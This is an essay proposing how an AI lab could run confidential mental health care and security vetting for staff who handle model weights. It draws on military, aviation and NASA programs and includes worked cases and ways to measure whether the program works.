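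The difference affected how the Army treated soldiers. At one of the less successful clinics, a soldier under 24-hour observation had to sleep on a cot at the unit's front desk, while one under similar observation at a better clinic slept at a sergeant's house. Four clinics are a small sample, and following advice doesn't necessarily mean recovery, but the gap is large. A lab could copy the arrangement by giving each compartment a regular clinician who works for an outside clinic.

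In *Embedded Psychological Resources*, Young, Morrow and colleagues draw on their experience as military psychologists to explain the risk of getting too close to a unit. An embedded psychologist may be someone's therapist in the morning and teammate in the afternoon, so the limits of confidentiality have to be clearer than in an ordinary clinic. A single suspected breach can stop a whole unit from using the service. Each psychologist saw more people seek help after being embedded, though they present this only as anecdote.

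US Cyber Command, whose staff do secret computer work around the clock, is the setting most like a secure AI lab. Two clinicians began working inside its offices in May 2026, but there are no results yet. A visit to the main clinic had taken staff about three hours, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM and Kimbrough team up for on-site mental health care* (2026). An absence that long is also hard to explain to colleagues.

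### Peer support for pilots, private talks for astronauts

In a peer support program, pilots talk in confidence to trained volunteers who are also pilots. European airlines have had to offer a support program since February 14, 2021, according to the Swedish regulator Transportstyrelsen's guidance, *Implementeringsstöd Support Programme* (2021). Britain kept the rule after leaving the European Union. The British text, the CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.215 Support programme*, calls for a "proactive and non-punitive" program.

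The guidance on this rule contains much of what a lab would need. Pilots can refer themselves, and the program should help them get professional advice and temporary relief from flying (CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.215(a) Support programme*). The airline may receive only anonymous information, such as combined statistics, unless the pilot consents (CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.215(b) Support programme*). At a workshop shortly before the rule took effect, a speaker argued that pilots need a "safe harbour zone" so that they don't hide their problems (EASA (2020)).

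There is much less evidence that peer support works. *Recommended Practices Related to Data Collection in Aviation Peer Support Programs* (2025) reports that advocates recommend it because experts judged it safe and effective enough. Slides from a symposium held by the European aviation regulator, EASA (2025), report that 87% of cases involved problems that moderately or significantly affected the pilot's life, and that over 90% of users were satisfied. So pilots do bring real problems to their peers, but these figures cover only the pilots who came and don't show whether anyone recovered or flew more safely.

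In some workplaces, hardly anyone asks for support. *Mental health & resilience in crews of emergency medical service helicopters* (Ziehr, Kramer and Pracz, 2026) found four requests for support across 1,383 potentially distressing missions flown by a German air rescue service over two years. The researchers, who work for the service, suggest that crews didn't feel they needed help because they trusted each other and talked after missions. That may be right, but there would also be few requests if crews were afraid to ask.

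NASA avoids this problem by holding private, unrecorded video talks with everyone on the space station every two weeks. Beven's paper, *NASA's Behavioral Health and Performance Services for Long Duration Human Spaceflight Missions*, lists the topics covered every time, including sleep, workload, mood, family and relations with the ground. Because the talks are routine, an astronaut doesn't have to decide that things are bad enough to call, and nobody can infer anything from the appointment. Beven gives no outcome data, and NASA has no comparison group of astronauts who went without the talks.

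Respected people can also make care seem more ordinary. After the Artemis II flight around the moon in 2026, the astronauts told reporters that psychiatrists and psychologists had supported them and that they had carried medication for anxiety (Psychiatric Times' *Psychiatric Lessons Learned From the Artemis II Mission*). A senior researcher who mentioned using the lab's clinic would probably encourage more staff to use it than company posters would.

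### Easier medical rules and protected error reports

American regulators have mainly tried to reduce the consequences pilots face for admitting to a problem. In 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting some pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants. It also gave pilots who had hidden depression or its treatment six months to come forward without civil penalties. In 2024, it let the doctors who examine pilots approve some people with a history of mild anxiety or depression without first referring the case to the agency.

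An FAA advisory committee went further in April 2024 by recommending, among 24 measures, a way for pilots to disclose a previously hidden condition without punishment. In September 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to act on the committee's recommendations.

These reforms respond to a real problem. *Breaking the Pilot Healthcare Barrier* (Hoffman, Bjerke and Tvaryanas, 2022) cites a survey of 173 Air Force pilots in which only 38% felt comfortable telling their flight surgeon about something that might ground them. The paper called for studies to test possible remedies, but no published study yet appears to show that the new rules bring more pilots into care.

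The Defense Department has also narrowed its questions about mental health. A form introduced in 2023 asks people who need a security clearance about psychiatric hospital stays and treatment in the past five years, while the old form asked whether they had ever had any (Military Health System's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances*).

People in aviation have had longer to learn how to collect reports of mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

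The FAA set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes the names before passing on what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental, noncriminal violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way.

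Pilots and others have since filed about two million reports. This is strong evidence that people will admit to mistakes when someone other than their regulator receives the report. It is weaker evidence that reporting makes flying safer, because flying has become safer for many reasons and nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented. The number of reports also can't show how common mistakes are, since it depends on how willing people are to report them.

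### A design for a lab

An AI lab could combine these parts at modest cost, starting with access controls. If no single person can copy model weights, the lab has much less need to know which staff are depressed. The same controls should apply to the chief scientist and a new engineer, and a diagnosis should not change them.

Treatment should be separate from fitness-for-duty decisions, which are formal judgments on whether someone may do sensitive work now. A clinician from an outside practice treats staff and tells the lab nothing. If the lab needs a fitness evaluation, a different clinician does it, and only for people in a short, published list of jobs, such as those that control access to model weights. A manager has to request the evaluation in writing and describe what the person did, not what illness they might have. The evaluator gives the lab one of three answers: fit, fit with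 stated limits, or not fit for now.

The Navy reasonably objects to separating the two completely. Clinicians who had no contact with commanders used to judge sailors' fitness on the sailors' word alone, according to a 2015 report quoted by the Pacific Fleet's submarine force. The evaluator in this design should therefore hear from the person's manager and colleagues. The treating clinician can also listen to a worried manager, but shouldn't reply or even confirm that the person is a patient.

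Every promise of confidentiality has exceptions, and staff should be able to read them on one page before their first appointment. Counselors whom the US military provides for informal help keep no notes of their sessions, but they have to report suicidal or homicidal intentions and domestic violence, as Young and colleagues explain. A lab's list might contain four exceptions:

- The person is in immediate danger of suicide.
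- The person seriously threatens to hurt someone.
- The law or a court requires disclosure, as with suspected child abuse.
- The person has one of the listed jobs, is too impaired to do it safely, and refuses to step back. The clinician may then ask for a fitness evaluation, without giving the reason.

Debts, affairs, past drug use and doubts about the company aren't on the list. The fourth exception needs the patient's written agreement in advance and will put some people off, which is a reason to keep the number of listed jobs small.

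Stepping back from sensitive work should be temporary. The person should keep their salary, title, credit on papers and vesting of company shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. They should also know from the start when they will return and who decides. In nuclear units, a suspension can last up to a year, and the commander decides when it ends. A lab could instead set a six-week period, after which access returns automatically unless the person asks for longer or an evaluator has found them unfit.

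Finally, the lab should make everyone take leave and rotate out of sensitive work, so that nobody can infer anything from an absence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both measures at level 4 to detect misconduct, but the same schedule could also give people rest and provide cover for those who need longer. People should rotate to work outside any compartment, because at level 5 moving between the most sensitive compartments would need a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period.

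### Two cases in a compartment of 120

Suppose 120 people work in one compartment. Each takes four weeks of leave a year and spends six weeks on less sensitive work every two years. On an average day, about nine people are on leave (120 × 4/52) and seven are on rotation (120 × 3/52).

One researcher has slept about four hours a night for two months and feels hopeless. She books an appointment through the outside practice's website, so the lab can't see the booking. The clinician diagnoses insomnia and depression. She has no plan to harm herself, so none of the exceptions to confidentiality applies.

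They agree on treatment and, because she keeps missing details, a break from night work and approving file transfers. She asks to rotate early, and the practice sends the lab a note saying she needs different duties for six weeks. Her manager moves two projects. On Monday the security team's software removes her from the access list, as it does for everyone who rotates.

Six weeks later she is sleeping better and gets her access back. If she were still unwell, she could extend the break. If she became suicidal, the clinician would call emergency services and the friend or relative she named at her first appointment. Similarly, NASA asks astronauts before a flight, when they can think about it calmly, who should give them bad news from home.

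The second researcher gives a talk at a conference. Afterwards a friendly stranger offers him $5,000 for an hour of "consulting" on how labs prepare their training data. He says he'll think about it. On the flight home he starts to worry, partly because he didn't refuse.

He calls the security team, which needs to know everything about the approach, including the stranger's name, what the stranger asked and how he answered. The team thanks him, tells him how to respond if the stranger writes again, and checks whether anyone has approached his colleagues, and he keeps his access. His manager hears only that he will miss next month's conference, and his clinician, if he has one, hears nothing from the lab.

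| | Insomnia and depression | Offer of money |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician learns | Her symptoms, working hours and home life | Only what he chooses to tell |
| Manager learns | That her duties change for six weeks | That he will miss a conference |
| Security team learns | That her rotation starts on Monday | Everything about the approach |

The second case is harder if he owes money and has already accepted the $5,000. The lab could borrow from aviation and promise that anyone who reports an approach within ten days, and before revealing any secret, will keep their job and face no punishment, even if they took the money. The security team might still limit his access while it checks what he reported, but it should tell him why and for how long.

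He might also tell only his clinician. The clinician should urge him to report the contact and offer to sit with him while he calls, but shouldn't make the call for him. A lab that objected to this could try to add contact with foreign agents to its list of exceptions, if the law allowed it. But a man who knew that rule would probably not mention the stranger to his clinician, so the lab would learn no more than before and nobody would be urging him to report it.

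### Where the design could fail

Sealing records will sometimes keep a lab from learning that a staff member is dangerous. The Germanwings copilot's doctors knew things about him that his airline didn't. The fourth exception reduces this risk and the two-person rule reduces it further, but neither protects a training method that someone has memorized. A lab that adopts this design accepts that risk because it expects to hear about many more problems early.

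Clinicians can pass on some information without identifying anyone. If a dozen people from a large compartment describe sleeping five hours a night, they could tell managers that exhaustion is common there. They shouldn't do this for a team of eight, where everybody would guess who had talked.

Absences are also easier to notice in small teams. If six people took the same leave and rotations as the 120, usually no more than one of them would be away at a time. A six-week absence would stand out, especially if the person had been crying in a meeting. In *Pilots Peer support in small A.O.C*, a presentation on small airlines, Bartoccini lists anonymity as one of their problems and notes that an outside program may be their only workable option. A lab can also use an outside practice, and can pool the rotations of several small teams, but it should tell staff that colleagues may still guess why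 they are away.

The law would prevent a lab from copying the military. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking staff about their health unless the questions are job-related and justified by business necessity. A compulsory monthly questionnaire about depression would be legally risky, so regular checks on how people are coping should be voluntary, and the answers should go to the outside practice. The act also requires employers to keep medical information separate from ordinary personnel files.

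Rules on disclosure differ by country. The European Business Aviation Association complains that most national laws in Europe let a doctor who suspects a pilot is suicidal inform prosecutors but not the aviation authority. A lab with offices in London, Zurich and San Francisco may therefore need three versions of its page of exceptions to confidentiality. If its staff also need government clearances, the lab has to state on that page that the government may ask about treatment, whatever the lab has promised.

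Secrecy can also interfere with treatment itself. *Sixteenth Air Force mental health Airmen offer pathways to resiliency*, from Joint Base San Antonio, advises people in classified jobs at the US Air Force's information warfare command to turn to the colleagues beside them for support. This is sensible advice, though sometimes those colleagues are the cause of the person's distress.

Most patients don't need to reveal secrets to get help. A researcher with insomnia can describe her hours, her quarrel with a reviewer and her fear of making a mistake without explaining the training method. The lab should state in writing that staff may talk about all of these. But a researcher who can't sleep because of what an unreleased model did in a test would need to reveal secrets to explain the problem, so the lab could add one or two clinicians to the compartment's access list. Those clinicians would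 then have to obey the lab's secrecy rules, so their contracts should state that the security team can't question them about patients.

An outside clinic would also be a target for spies, because its notes would show which staff are in debt, having an affair or close to quitting. In 2020, a hacker used stolen therapy notes to blackmail patients of the Finnish company Vastaamo. The clinic should therefore write down as little as the law allows and protect its notes about as well as the lab protects its research.

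### Stricter vetting or less of it

Supporters of stricter vetting can argue that wrongly removing a researcher's access does less harm than wrongly allowing it, because a lab can restore access but can't recover a training method once a rival state has it. They can also argue that voluntary care doesn't stop someone who joined in order to steal, and that if missile officers accept close scrutiny, people who may be building something just as dangerous could be expected to accept it too.

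The comparison of mistakes leaves out the effect on colleagues. If a researcher loses her access after admitting to depression, her colleagues learn to keep quiet, and the lab can't recover the information they withhold. Medical questions wouldn't identify a planted thief, because he would lie. The lab should rely on checks that don't depend on his answers, such as confirming his identity, calling former employers and logging what he copies. Missile officers are a fair comparison for the few people who could release a model's weights or switch off its safeguards, but much less so for other staff.

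Others think labs should vet people less than they do now. They argue that no test identifies future traitors, that background checks burden people with family abroad the most, and that managers could use security as an excuse to get rid of critics. Talented people can also work for a company that asks fewer questions. These are all reasons to avoid intrusive vetting, but people have already applied to Anthropic under false identities, and a simple identity check would catch some of them without asking anyone about their private life.

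On balance, the evidence favors basic checks for everyone who handles secrets and deeper ones for the few who could do great harm alone. The lab should keep shrinking that second group by requiring two people for more actions. Lie detectors and personality tests have too poor a record to be the basis for deciding who gets in.

### How to tell whether it works

The obvious measure of success is the share of people who return to duty, but that share depends heavily on whom the lab counts. DVIDS, a US military news service, reassures sailors that nearly 90% of those who get help from embedded clinicians stay on full duty or return to it. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Navy Embedded Mental Health* (Lippy, 2025) gives almost the same figure for the Navy's surface ships in the Pacific.

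Smith, Zouris and MacGregor, in *Mental Health Disorders Impact U.S. Navy Shipboard Personnel, 2016–2020*, found that only about 12% of sailors whom the Navy had put on limited duty or evacuated for mental health reasons returned. Both figures can be right because they describe different groups. Of the 101,981 sailors in the study, 21% used mental health services and 2.5% went on limited duty, so about 88% of those who sought help never left full duty. The 12% return rate applies only to the much smaller group who did. Some of that group left the Navy because their term ended, so the figure may make treatment look less effective than it was.

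A lab should publish both how many of its clinic's users are still doing their jobs and how many of those who stepped back have returned. If 30 people use the clinic in a year, three step back and two of those return, the first figure is 29 of 30 and the second is two of three. Someone deciding whether to book a first appointment mainly needs the first figure, while someone deciding whether to step back needs the second.

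Clinicians shouldn't have a target for either figure. Lippy wants return to duty to be the Navy's main measure, but he has seen clinicians hesitate to recommend that a sailor leave, even as the sailor got worse. In an AI lab, the same pressure could send someone back to work before they were ready.

Another useful measure is the share of referrals that people make themselves, rather than a manager or colleague making them. In a lab that people trust, more should refer themselves, and earlier. Suppose 12 people refer themselves in the first year and others refer six, a self-referral share of 67%. The share rises to 80% if self-referrals double to 24, but also if they stay at 12 and others refer only three people, perhaps because colleagues have stopped speaking up. The lab therefore needs the counts as well as the share.

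| Measure | Encouraging sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referrals and referrals by others | Self-referrals rise while referrals by others hold steady | Staff may simply be more distressed than before |
| Distress in an anonymous survey, compared with clinic use | The gap narrows | Distressed people may skip the survey |
| Wait for a first appointment | One or two weeks, as many embedded Navy clinicians report | A short wait may mean that nobody dares to come |
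| Return after stepping back | Most people return and are still there a year later | Clinicians may send people back too early |
| Days between a suspicious approach and the report | The delay shrinks | The lab never learns of approaches that nobody reports |

An outside body should collect these numbers, combine them across the whole lab and publish them once a year, because monthly figures for a compartment of 120 could reveal who had stepped back. The lab could also start the program in half of its larger compartments and add the others a year later. If anonymous surveys then showed that more of the distressed people were getting help in the first group than in the second, the lab would have better evidence for its program than most airlines and armed forces have for theirs.
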